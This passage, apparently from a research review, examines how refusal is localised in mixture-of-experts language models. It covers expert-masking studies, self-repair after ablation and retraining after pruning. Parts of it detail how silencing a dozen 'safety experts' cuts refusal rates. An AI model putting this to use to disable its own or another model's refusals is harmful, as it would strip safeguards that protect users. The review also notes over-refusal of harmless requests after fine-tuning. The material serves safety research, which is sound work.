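However, the number of tokens each expert processes might explain this. An expert that ranks near the top in every sample probably processes more tokens than one that ranks there only once, so masking it should disrupt more of whatever the model does. *SAFEx* also found that routing on harmless requests resembled routing on undisguised harmful ones, which makes it more likely that the masked experts also contribute to tasks unrelated to safety.

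Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, ran the missing control, which was to mask randomly chosen experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking the five or ten experts most active on safety-related requests lowered safety scores far more than masking random ones in most settings. In Qwen3, the experts most active on simple harmful requests overlapped by less than 3% with those most active on coding problems, which is evidence against the idea that the same few experts are most active on every kind of request. However, code is very unlike a request in ordinary prose, so harmless requests on similar subjects would make a stricter comparison.

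The effect of random masking depended heavily on the test. It lowered Qwen3's safety score only a little on simple harmful requests, but substantially on a harder set that hides the harmful request inside a more complex task. DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed the opposite pattern, with its score falling more on the simple requests. Sun and colleagues think Qwen3 has few alternative routes for handling the harder requests when the main ones fail.

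That explanation seems incomplete. Ten experts picked at random from Qwen3's 6,144 would, on average, fill fewer than one of the 384 places that a token passes through. If such a small change lowers safety noticeably, the model was probably close to the boundary between refusing and answering on many of the harder requests, and almost any disturbance would make it answer some of them. Before masking, it scored 100% on the simple requests and 88% on the harder ones, which fits this reading. A model that refuses by a wide margin can lose much of its tendency to refuse before its score changes. Qwen3's resilience on simple requests might therefore reflect that margin instead of redundancy.

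A random set can also include an important expert by chance. A good control would draw many random sets, each matched to the targeted experts for layer and for how often the router uses them. It would then compare the loss from silencing the targeted experts with the spread of losses from silencing the random sets.

### Evidence that refusal is distributed

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) found little separation between the experts that handle harmful and harmless prompts. Mixtral has 256 experts, and the router used 216 of them about equally for both. Covering 80% of the routing took 174 experts on harmful prompts and 176 on harmless ones. These counts come from only ten prompts of each kind, and Siddiky chose the cut-off for "about equally" by inspecting the data.

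Siddiky then suppressed five experts and compared the model's answers to 100 harmful prompts with and without them. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. Suppressing another five experts, chosen by a different measure of importance, lowered refusals from 34 to 22. In the first test, 18 prompts lost their refusal and 8 gained one, an imbalance that would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The second test was more convincing, with 15 lost and 3 gained, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the unmodified model refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other, a difference about as large as the changes from suppressing experts.

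The choice of experts is more informative than the size of the drop in refusal. Both sets consisted of experts that scored higher on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, so they would not have been identified as safety experts from their routing, yet suppressing them lowered refusal. Refusal may depend on many experts, or losing any five of Mixtral's 256 experts may disturb the model enough to weaken refusal along with its other abilities. Siddiky prefers the first explanation and concludes that safety-relevant routing in Mixtral is distributed. The second remains possible because the experiment had no random control or test of ordinary abilities.

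Before masking, Mixtral refused 70.8% of harmful requests in *SAFEx*, at least twice the rate in Siddiky's runs. Differences between the requests probably account for most of that gap. Because the starting rates differ so much, the 20-point drop in *SAFEx* and the 10-point drop in Siddiky's runs can't be ranked against each other, even though both studies used Mixtral.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, examined where the refusal signal lies in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE, and compared its location with the experts that routing statistics would identify as safety experts. The statistics were a useful guide only in GPT-OSS-20B. In the other two models, they did no better than picking experts at random. The refusal signal was spread unevenly over several experts and layers, and some of it lay outside the experts. In GPT-OSS-20B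 and Mixtral, the part outside the experts seemed to matter more when general safety instructions came before the request. Attention, which carries information from those instructions to later tokens, may be responsible, but the researchers did not test it separately.

Even in GPT-OSS-20B, the concentration depended on the counting method. A few experts stood out when Marbut and colleagues counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, but the concentration largely disappeared when they counted all four experts that the model uses per token in each layer. The first of these has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. The formula for routing counts in *SAFEx* also treats each token as using one expert per layer, although its models use between two and eight. If the *SAFEx* researchers counted that way in practice, the experts they list as most used might stand out less than the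 counts suggest.

Marbut and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the findings. Their routing statistics may have picked out experts that detect harmful content, while other experts produce the refusal. The masking experiment in *SAFEx* targeted experts linked to the response, so it could have found experts important for refusal that simpler statistics would miss.

Work on improving safety also suggests that more than a dozen experts are involved. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) selects experts to adjust and finds the best balance between safety and ordinary ability when it selects about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, which is 96 to 160 of the 1,024 experts in OLMoE. Smaller selections improved safety too little. However, strengthening a behaviour may require changing many more experts than disrupting it does, so these figures don't estimate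 how many experts produce refusals in an unmodified model.

### Targeted damage that did no more than random damage

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared targeted and random damage in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images and has no router or experts. They ranked its components by their apparent importance for refusal, then deleted half of the parameters in the top 30 (50% sparsity). They did the same to ten random sets of 30, and to the 51 components outside the top 30.

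| Components pruned | Coherent refusals | Incoherent answers | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 ranked most important for refusal | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 chosen at random, average of ten trials | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |

The targeted and random results were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.37). Someone who saw only the first two rows might have attributed the 6.5-point loss to the particular 30 components selected, although 30 random ones cause a similar loss. Comparing the masking of twelve chosen experts with no masking could lead to the same mistake.

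The experiment had limited power to find a difference. A random set of 30 out of 81 components shares about 11 with the targeted set. The pruning method also removes the parameters that contribute least to a component's output, so the damaged components probably kept much of their function, whereas a silenced expert keeps none. Sun and colleagues did find a difference between targeted and random masking in MoE models, so the null result from LLaVA shouldn't be assumed to hold for them. The LLaVA result mainly shows that a plausible ranking of safety components can fail to predict which losses matter.

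Elluru and colleagues also scored incoherent answers separately from refusals. When they pruned the whole model at 50% sparsity, coherent refusals fell from 39% to 22%. Harmful compliance also fell, from 61% to about 56%, because 22% of the answers no longer made sense. *SAFEx* reports only refusal rates, so some of the refusals its models lost may have become incoherent answers rather than harmful ones. But masking a dozen experts should cause far less general damage than deleting half of a model's parameters, so incoherence probably explains only a small part of the 22-point drop in refusals in *SAFEx*.

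The evidence for localised refusal and the evidence for distributed refusal conflict less than they seem to. Marbut and colleagues looked for where a signal is present, while the masking experiments measured what happens when experts are disabled. A signal could be present in many experts even if later layers rely mainly on a few of them, and refusal could depend on an expert that carries no such signal. The results so far favour an uneven spread, in which some experts matter much more than average but disabling any one small group does not eliminate most refusals. Testing whether this holds without substitutes would require disabling a group together with the experts that can take over from it.

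### Comparison with brief inactivation of a brain area

Masking is fast and reversible, like injecting a drug into a brain area. A neuroscientist would probably treat the 22-point loss as an acute deficit and hesitate to read it as a measure of the experts' importance, because rats can lose a skill when muscimol silences a brain area but keep it after a permanent lesion there.

In some respects, the model is a better experimental subject than an animal. A drug takes hours to wear off, and an animal may be more tired or more practised by the next test. With a model, the experimenter can switch the masking on and off between two answers to the same request, and testing doesn't change the parameters. Hundreds of random controls would be impractical in monkeys but take only computing time in a model.

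The comparison fails most clearly over whether another part replaces the silenced one. Other brain areas may become more active within minutes of an injection, but no neighbouring area takes the silenced area's place in the circuit. In a masked MoE layer, the next-ranked expert replaces the silenced one. Zeroing is therefore closer to what the drug does. A researcher who wants to compare the immediate loss in a model with that in an animal should start with zeroing, then use masking to find out what the replacement experts change.

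The time of testing also matters in the animal but not in the model, because the animal's brain can start to adjust while the drug is still working. The result may therefore depend on whether the experimenter tests after twenty minutes or three hours.

Twelve experts scattered through a model also have little in common with a brain area. An injection silences most of the cells in one place, whatever the animal is doing, whereas masking an expert directly affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to it, and the rest of its layer works almost as before. A closer parallel is the scattered set of hippocampal cells that researchers silenced in mice. The cells that replaced them represented the same place but not its association with cocaine. The experts that replace a safety expert might likewise process a harmful request competently without contributing to the refusal. Masking would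 then make the model refuse less often without impairing its understanding of the request. An experimenter could check this by asking the masked model to classify requests as harmful or harmless.

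## Self-repair when parts of a language model are removed

When an expert is masked, the router replaces it with another from the same layer. Later layers can also respond to the loss, even when the expert is zeroed and the router adds no replacement. Researchers first noticed such responses in dense models, which have no routers or experts. They call the response self-repair if the outputs of later components change in a way that offsets part of the effect of removing an earlier one. This happens while the model processes a single piece of text, without any change to its parameters.

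### Direct and total effects

A language model chooses the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Each component of the model, such as a feed-forward network or an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer), adds its output to a running sum, from which the model computes the logits. A component can raise a token's logit directly, through its own share of the final sum, or indirectly, by changing what later components add.

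McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured two effects of removing a component from a language model. The direct effect is the change in a logit when every other component keeps the output it had in the intact model. The total effect, which silencing experiments measure, is the change when later components can respond to the removal.

One might expect the total effect to be the larger loss, because later components also lose an input they rely on. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, it was usually the smaller one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the difference as their measure:

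self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed component's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit fell by 0.8 instead, self-repair would be −0.3 because later components made the drop larger, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. When an expert is silenced, the measured drop in refusals might understate the expert's importance because of self-repair or overstate it because of breakage.

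### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it finishes a sentence about two people, for instance one that mentions Mary and John going to a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and they measured the margin between its logit and the logit for "John". Three heads, which they called name movers, copied the right name into the answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with average values, the margin fell by only 5%.

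Other heads now raised the right name's logit directly. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. Four of these had closely resembled the name movers before the removal, but the others had behaved differently, and one of them had mainly copied the wrong name. The researchers also found two heads that lowered the right name's logit in the intact model.

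Researchers had suspected that the backups were a result of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout, on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the logit, the model's raw score for an answer.

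Some of that 70% came from a reduction in what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, in which late feed-forward layers tended to lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token. These layers lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was removed.

Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of how this can look like repair. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. But no other component has taken over. The 0.3x loss is the early component's total effect in the intact model, including its effect on the later one. If a true backup had taken over, the model would still depend on a component that an experimenter could remove next. The same amount of self-repair can therefore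 mean that a behaviour is more fragile than the small loss suggests, or that the loss accurately reflects the component's effect.

### Partial repair with several causes

Both of these early studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in several families of models and measured the effects on ordinary training text. Removing heads in later layers often led to self-repair on average, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own direct effect, so the model predicted better without the head. An average repair of 70% on one set of prompts is therefore a poor basis for correcting the loss measured on another.

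They found two main mechanisms, one of which involves no component doing anything new. Before computing the logits, a model divides the running sum by a measure of its size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor in the intact model and S′ the divisor after removal,

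change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

For example, if the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than a third of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

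This mechanism could do little to preserve refusal, because the final normalisation scales all the logits together and doesn't change which token ranks first. If removing a component makes "Sure" a more likely opening than "Sorry", rescaling can't reverse the order. Recovery measured by a single logit could therefore be substantial but have almost no effect on what the model writes.

In the other mechanism, a small number of neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network, erase less when a head is removed. In Llama-7B, a model from Meta, the most helpful neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. The components that compensate for a safety expert may likewise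 differ between kinds of request.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest why true backups might exist. On their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves on the current guess, and several heads can do the same job. The earliest one does it and signals that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. As evidence, they report that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small also copy names in other kinds of text, and that they start doing so when they receive the input that normally goes to the name movers. But some important kinds of heads don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't cover the whole network. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

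### Removal as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to step in after an ablation (removing or replacing a component's output) were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model. In their view, the ablation only changes the signal they respond to. Testing this requires weakening the signal gradually, as a pharmacologist tests a drug at several doses.

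Researchers asked four chat models from different developers (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's ability to tell the two statements in a pair apart.

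The dose, λ, sets how much of the core's signal remains. If a core neuron's activation is a on the statement shown to the model and a′ on its partner, a dose of λ sets the activation to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, its activation is halfway between its values for true and false, so it no longer distinguishes them. At −1, it has the value for the opposite answer.

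Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, doses of +1, 0 and −1 correspond to activations of 6, 4 and 2. Setting the activation to zero, a common way of removing a neuron, is a dose of −2, which goes well beyond removing the signal and makes the true statement look more false than the false one does. For the false statement, the same zero is a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal, so zeroing the neuron on both statements gives them opposite treatments.

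Replacing the activation with its average is better, because the dose is then close to 0 on average if the reference set is balanced. For individual statements, the dose can still be far from 0. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as high as 5.1, because when a and a′ are close, even a slight error produces a large dose. This also complicates the earlier proposal to test for permissive experts by replacing an expert's output with its average.

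### The straight-line law

For each later component r, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution, E_r, to the margin between the right and wrong answers. They swapped the component's activation for the one it would have on the partner statement and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive E_r means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They repeated this with the core at different doses and found that, between −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

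E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the component's contribution when the core's signal is gone, and the slope γ_r is the change in contribution per unit of dose. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

A neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has an own_r of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398.

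| Dose to the core | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.791 |
| +0.5 | −0.592 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.393 |
| −0.5 | −0.194 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | +0.005 |

The line fits well at both ends, where the measured contribution was about −0.76 in the intact model and +0.04 at full reversal. Removing the signal (a dose of 0) raises the neuron's contribution by 0.398, which would look like repair in a before-and-after comparison. But the neuron still pushes towards the wrong answer, about half as strongly as before. This illustrates Ahmad and colleagues' claim that apparent recruitment is often the release of an opposition that was already present.

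The researchers examined 81 components that the core's signal could reach. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13 components, 7 had slopes indistinguishable from zero and 6 narrowly missed the threshold. The proportion of counterweights may not hold for the models as a whole, because the researchers selected components whose parameters linked them to words such as "true" and "fake".

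They then measured contributions at +0.5 and −0.5, doses they had not used to fit the lines. The lines explained from 65% of the variation in Mistral to 91% in Llama (held-out R²). This rules out sharp jumps for most of these components, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly straight. The new doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well, and a gentle curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond −1, the responses flattened out and the lines usually failed.

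Two further results suggest that these responses exist before any intervention. The more closely a later component's input parameters matched the core's output, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The same pattern appeared in versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three components checked, so this mechanism differs from the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found.

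### Released opposition or a backup that switches on

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a different account of self-repair in GPT-2 Small, in which the backup heads are dormant until the name movers fail. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

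Gong and colleagues measure how much more harm removing a head does once the name movers are gone. Ranking heads by this increase separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.665. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. When they removed the name movers but held the heads selected by their method at the original outputs, the margin fell sharply.

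These findings show that the changes in the backup heads matter, but not that the heads switch on, because Gong and colleagues compared only two states, with and without the name movers. Three kinds of component could increase their contribution equally between those states, as in this invented example.

| Dose to the core | Opposition that lifts | Backup that responds gradually | Backup that switches on |
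|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

The gradual backup looks dormant in the intact model because its own support for the right answer cancels its response to the core. In a small example from Mistral-7B, one neuron has an own_r of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues class it as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but it is also a backup in the ordinary sense. Their count of 52 counterweights therefore includes at least one component that does more than stop opposing the right answer.

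The example also shows a weakness in the earlier test for takeover, which requires that losing B do more harm after A is gone than before. Suppose the core, A, adds 10 to a margin, and B is the opposition that lifts, subtracting 4 only while A's signal is present. The intact margin is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing B alone raises it to 10. Removing A's signal lowers it to 0, and removing B as well leaves it at 0. Losing B is therefore harmless after A is gone and beneficial before, so B passes the test (0 > −4) even though it never helps. The joint loss of 6 also exceeds the sum of the separate losses, 6 − 4 = 2. A valid test must therefore also require that losing B after A does harm, or R(A) − R(A and B) > 0.

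Ahmad and colleagues also applied their dose scale to GPT-2 Small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that had been labelled as backups. The steepest slope by far belonged to a head already known to suppress whatever the model is about to predict. The straight-line responses count against a sharp switch in those seven heads, but reduced opposition can't fully explain the recovery. About 95% of the margin survived in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and a component that only stops opposing can't supply it. Other heads must have supported the right name, either all along or once the name movers were gone.

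One head's response fell and then rose. When the researchers also fixed the output of the suppressing head, which lay between the first head and the core, the curve became nearly straight. A bend in a dose curve is therefore weak evidence of a switch until the experimenter has checked for such intermediaries. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that doesn't respond to the core in the intact model might still activate when the core fails, and their results don't rule it out.

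Both kinds of backup resemble unmasking in patients, in which damage reveals a capacity the brain already had. Recovery through lifted opposition is closer to the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion freed a visual structure from inhibition. Unmasking implies that the patient now depends on the unmasked area and could lose the ability again if that area were damaged. A model that has only lost some opposition does not depend on a new component in this way.

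### A dose experiment on a safety expert

None of these experiments measured refusal or used an MoE model. They concern single words, either a name or a verdict of true or false, whereas a refusal spans many tokens. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that safety counterweights might explain why refusal partly recovers after researchers remove a signal for it. Counterweights to refusal may be weaker than those they found, since models learn most of their refusals late in training.

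A dose experiment on a safety expert would need pairs of harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording. In the simplest case, the router selects the expert only for the harmful request. Zeroing the expert on that request is then a dose of −1, because later layers receive the expert's signal for the harmless request, which is zero. This is a stronger intervention than making the expert uninformative, which is a dose of 0. If the straight-line law held, a counterweight would appear to help twice as much at −1 as at 0. Masking has no fixed place on the scale, because the replacement expert adds its own signal.

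Measured loss understates how fragile refusal is only if some later component supports refusal at a dose of 0 and also removing that component lowers the refusal rate further. If the component only stops pushing towards an answer, removing it should not reduce refusal, and the measured loss needs no correction for a hidden backup. Doses between 0 and +1 would then show whether a true backup responds gradually or switches on abruptly.

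Routers make such a curve harder to interpret. As the dose changes, a later router may suddenly select a different expert, and this could cause a jump even if every expert responded smoothly. To check for this, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with later routers fixed to the choices they made in the intact model. If the jump disappeared, the routers caused it, but if it remained, it would be better evidence that a backup had switched on.

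The refusal rate alone could also mislead. If the intact model refuses by a wide margin, the rate might barely change at first and then drop sharply over a narrow range of doses. This would look like a switch even if every component responded linearly to the dose. The experiment should therefore record the margin between refusing and answering at each dose, and have a judge score the complete responses.

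## Retraining a model after damage

Unlike a brain, which changes with use, a model keeps the same parameters while it runs. A model that has lost twelve experts will therefore refuse as often on its ten-thousandth request as on its first, apart from random variation. Earlier text can influence later answers, but only within the same conversation. The closer counterpart of a patient's months of recovery is retraining, in which engineers show the damaged model examples and adjust its parameters to make the desired answers more likely.

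A retrained model learns from examples its engineers choose, whereas the finches that lost Nif sang normally again without practising. The examples can teach the model things it could not do before the damage, so a refusal rate that returns to its old level doesn't show that the old mechanism has returned.

### Recovery from the loss of whole layers

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four small chat models and then retrained them. The models have no routers or experts. The researchers mostly removed the layers that changed their input least, and measured six abilities before removal, after removal and after retraining. The table shows three of these abilities. Each cell gives the score after removal, then the score after retraining, both as percentages of the intact model's score.

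| Model | Layers removed | Calling software functions | Mathematics | Balanced refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0 → 88 | 7 → 38 | 75 → 104 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 21 | 80 → 96 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5 → 93 | 6 → 15 | 77 → 104 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4 → 97 | 2 → 21 | 85 → 96 |

The retraining used a million tokens, divided equally among examples of function calls, structured output, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general requests. The intact version of each model had written the answers, so the damaged model was learning to imitate the intact one. The researchers left the remaining parameters unchanged and trained small sets of additional parameters, called adapters, in every layer.

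Dhoka and colleagues measured refusal with 100 unsafe and 100 harmless requests. The intact models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe requests, and the damaged models refused 29% to 51%. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained one of 27 set phrases near the beginning, so some of this drop may reflect garbled text that counted as compliance. They did not judge whether the answers to unsafe requests were harmful.

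The balanced score in the table averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, so it can return to normal even if the model still refuses far fewer unsafe requests than it did before the damage. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones, for a balanced score of 73%. In another version of the experiment, a planning program chose the mixture of training examples and included no safety examples. After retraining on that mixture, the damaged Qwen model refused only 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones, for nearly the same balanced score of 72%.

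This version comes close to the test suggested earlier for permissive experts, which was to retrain a model on ordinary text and see whether refusal returns by itself. Refusal did not return in Qwen, even though the same retraining restored more than half of the intact model's score for function calling and for following instructions. That counts against the idea that the model had stopped refusing only because its later layers were receiving unfamiliar input. But the retraining examples showed the model answering request after request, which may have discouraged refusals. A fairer test would add harmless requests that the intact model refused, or use ordinary prose with no requests in it.

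Abilities also recovered at very different speeds. When retraining used 4.48 million tokens instead of one million, mathematics rose from 15–38% of the intact model's score to 29–58%, but function calling in SmolLM2 fell from 93% to 77%. From trial runs of up to 300,000 tokens, the researchers had estimated that mathematics would regain at most 10% of its original score in Qwen and 4% in SmolLM2, but longer retraining brought it to 29% and 34%. So if refusal fails to return after brief retraining, an experimenter can't tell whether it is lost or just slow to recover.

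The result also depends on which parameters retraining can change. When Dhoka and colleagues fully retrained the last three layers instead of adding adapters to every layer, Llama recovered about as well, but average recovery was 5 to 18 points worse in the other three models.

### Recovery from the loss of experts

Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026), in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, did a similar experiment on two MoE models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They treated a token's path through the experts as a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the one before. They then deleted the quarter or half of each layer's experts that the chain visits least often in the long run. Afterwards they retrained the models on 2,000 conversations, adding adapters only to the attention layers and leaving the router and the surviving experts unchanged.

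| GPT-OSS-20B | Prediction error (log-perplexity) | Language understanding | "Safety" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.17 | 74.2% | 58.2 |
| A quarter deleted, no retraining | 5.12 | 47.9% | 57.3 |
| A quarter deleted, retrained | 2.18 | 73.9% | 58.0 |
| Half deleted, retrained | 2.40 | 71.8% | 56.1 |
| Half deleted at random, retrained | 2.95 | 65.2% | 57.8 |

The safety score averages three tests, which cover gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, the repetition of common falsehoods, and moral reasoning about short stories. None of them measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The score also changes little when experts are deleted. Deleting a quarter of them without retraining more than doubled the prediction error but lowered the safety score by less than one point. In Qwen3-30B the score fell from 56.6 to 54.0 with a quarter of the experts deleted and to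 53.8 with half deleted, both after retraining.

In the other columns, retraining removed nearly all the extra prediction error without changing a single expert. The attention layers must either have taken over some of the lost work or learned to send the surviving experts input that those experts could already handle. A model can therefore recover from the loss of experts without any reorganisation within the remaining ones. It is unknown whether refusal would return in the same way, because Goel and colleagues did not measure it and Dhoka and colleagues measured it only in models without experts.

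### Repair or detour

Retraining can raise a safety score without correcting the parts that caused the failures. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* examines this problem in undamaged models, which could refuse a plainly worded harmful request but often answered the same request in disguise. Retraining might correct the experts that contribute to such answers, or it might change the router so that disguised requests reach those experts less often. This rerouting resembles compensation in patients.

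The researchers retrained OLMoE in two ways. In full fine-tuning, they adjusted every parameter. In their own method, RASA, they alternated between training selected experts to refuse while holding the router fixed, and training the router to route a disguised request more like its plain version while holding the experts fixed.

RASA selects the experts that the router uses more often when the model answers a disguised request than when it refuses the plain version. The paper calls these "safety-critical experts", but *SAFEx* uses the term for nearly the opposite, experts that safe behaviour depends on. Masking one of the experts in *SAFEx* should make the model refuse less often, while masking one of RASA's might make it refuse more often.

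To test whether retraining had repaired the original experts or taught the model to use different ones, the researchers recorded which experts the original model used while reading each disguised request. They then forced the retrained models to use the same experts while reading the request, but let them write their answers normally. The table gives harmlessness, the share of responses that a judge did not consider harmful, across three kinds of disguise.

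| OLMoE | With its own routing | With the original model's routing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10–0.47 | – |
| After full fine-tuning | 0.99–1.00 | 0.54–0.61 |
| After RASA | 1.00 | 0.94–0.96 |

Much of the improvement from full fine-tuning therefore depended on the new routing. In Mixtral, harmlessness after full fine-tuning also fell by about 0.4 when the researchers restored the original routing. The drop of 0.04 to 0.06 after RASA is about as large as the 0.04 to 0.05 by which a second judge scored a RASA-trained model lower than the first judge did.

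However, full fine-tuning did more than change the routing. Between 27% and 49% of its improvement remained after the original routing was restored, depending on the disguise. The researchers accept that it repaired some experts, but it also changed the attention layers, which may account for part of the improvement that remained.

Restoring the original routing may also exaggerate the role of the detour. Full fine-tuning adjusts the experts and the router together, so the original routes combine experts that the retrained model has rarely used together. RASA trains its experts with the router held fixed, so they are much better prepared for this test. After full fine-tuning, disguised requests activated the implicated experts only 15% to 18% less often than in the original model. That is a modest change for such a large effect on harmlessness, which is also some reason for caution. Forcing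 the original routes on harmless requests as well would show whether they disrupt the fine-tuned model in general.

The researchers ran two further tests on OLMoE. To test for necessity, they returned the experts RASA had selected for repair, 10% to 15% of each layer, to their original parameters, and harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Returning the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92. To test for sufficiency, they copied only the repaired experts into the original model, and harmlessness rose from 0.10 to 0.74.

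The random control is easier to pass than it appears, because each training run on a single kind of disguise adjusted only 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, and returning an unadjusted expert to its original parameters changes nothing. The necessity test shows that most of the improvement is in the experts RASA adjusted, but not that only these experts could have supported it. When the researchers used a different method that chose a partly different set of experts, harmlessness after training was within 0.02 of the original result.

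The repaired experts alone added 0.64 to harmlessness, and RASA's other changes alone added 0.21. Together these make 0.85, close to the full gain of 0.90, so if both tests used the same requests, the two parts worked almost independently.

Full fine-tuning also raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests to between 50% and 97%, compared with 9% to 24% after RASA. A harmlessness score doesn't measure this, so a model that refuses almost everything will appear to have recovered on any test that uses only harmful requests.

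The same routing test would also work on a model retrained after losing a safety expert. The experimenter would keep the expert masked and force the model to use its routes from just before retraining. If refusals disappeared, retraining had mainly changed which of the remaining experts the router selects. If refusals persisted, retraining had changed those experts themselves or the attention layers.

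### Spreading safety over more experts

Engineers can also prepare a model before it is damaged. If they train more experts to handle harmful requests, the next-ranked expert is more likely to work as a substitute when one is masked. Sun and colleagues designed their training method, MESA, to spread safety across experts in this way.

Sun and colleagues had to decide which experts to train. Experts that are already very active on safety-related requests have little room to improve. Rarely used experts have more, but the router must change a great deal before it selects them. They derive a lower bound on that change that is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the probability that the router selects the expert. For an expert selected a hundredth as often, the bound is ten times as large. They also argue that training rarely used experts damages ordinary abilities more.

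MESA therefore gives each expert a cost:

C(f) = 1 / [(f + a)(100 − f)²].

Here f is the expert's percentile rank by use, with 0 for the most used, and a is a constant. The cost is lowest at f = (100 − 2a)/3. With the values of a Sun and colleagues chose, this is the 20th percentile in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and about the 27th in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method favours experts that are used often but not most often, while keeping the overall pattern of use close to the original. The researchers then trained the selected experts together with the router.

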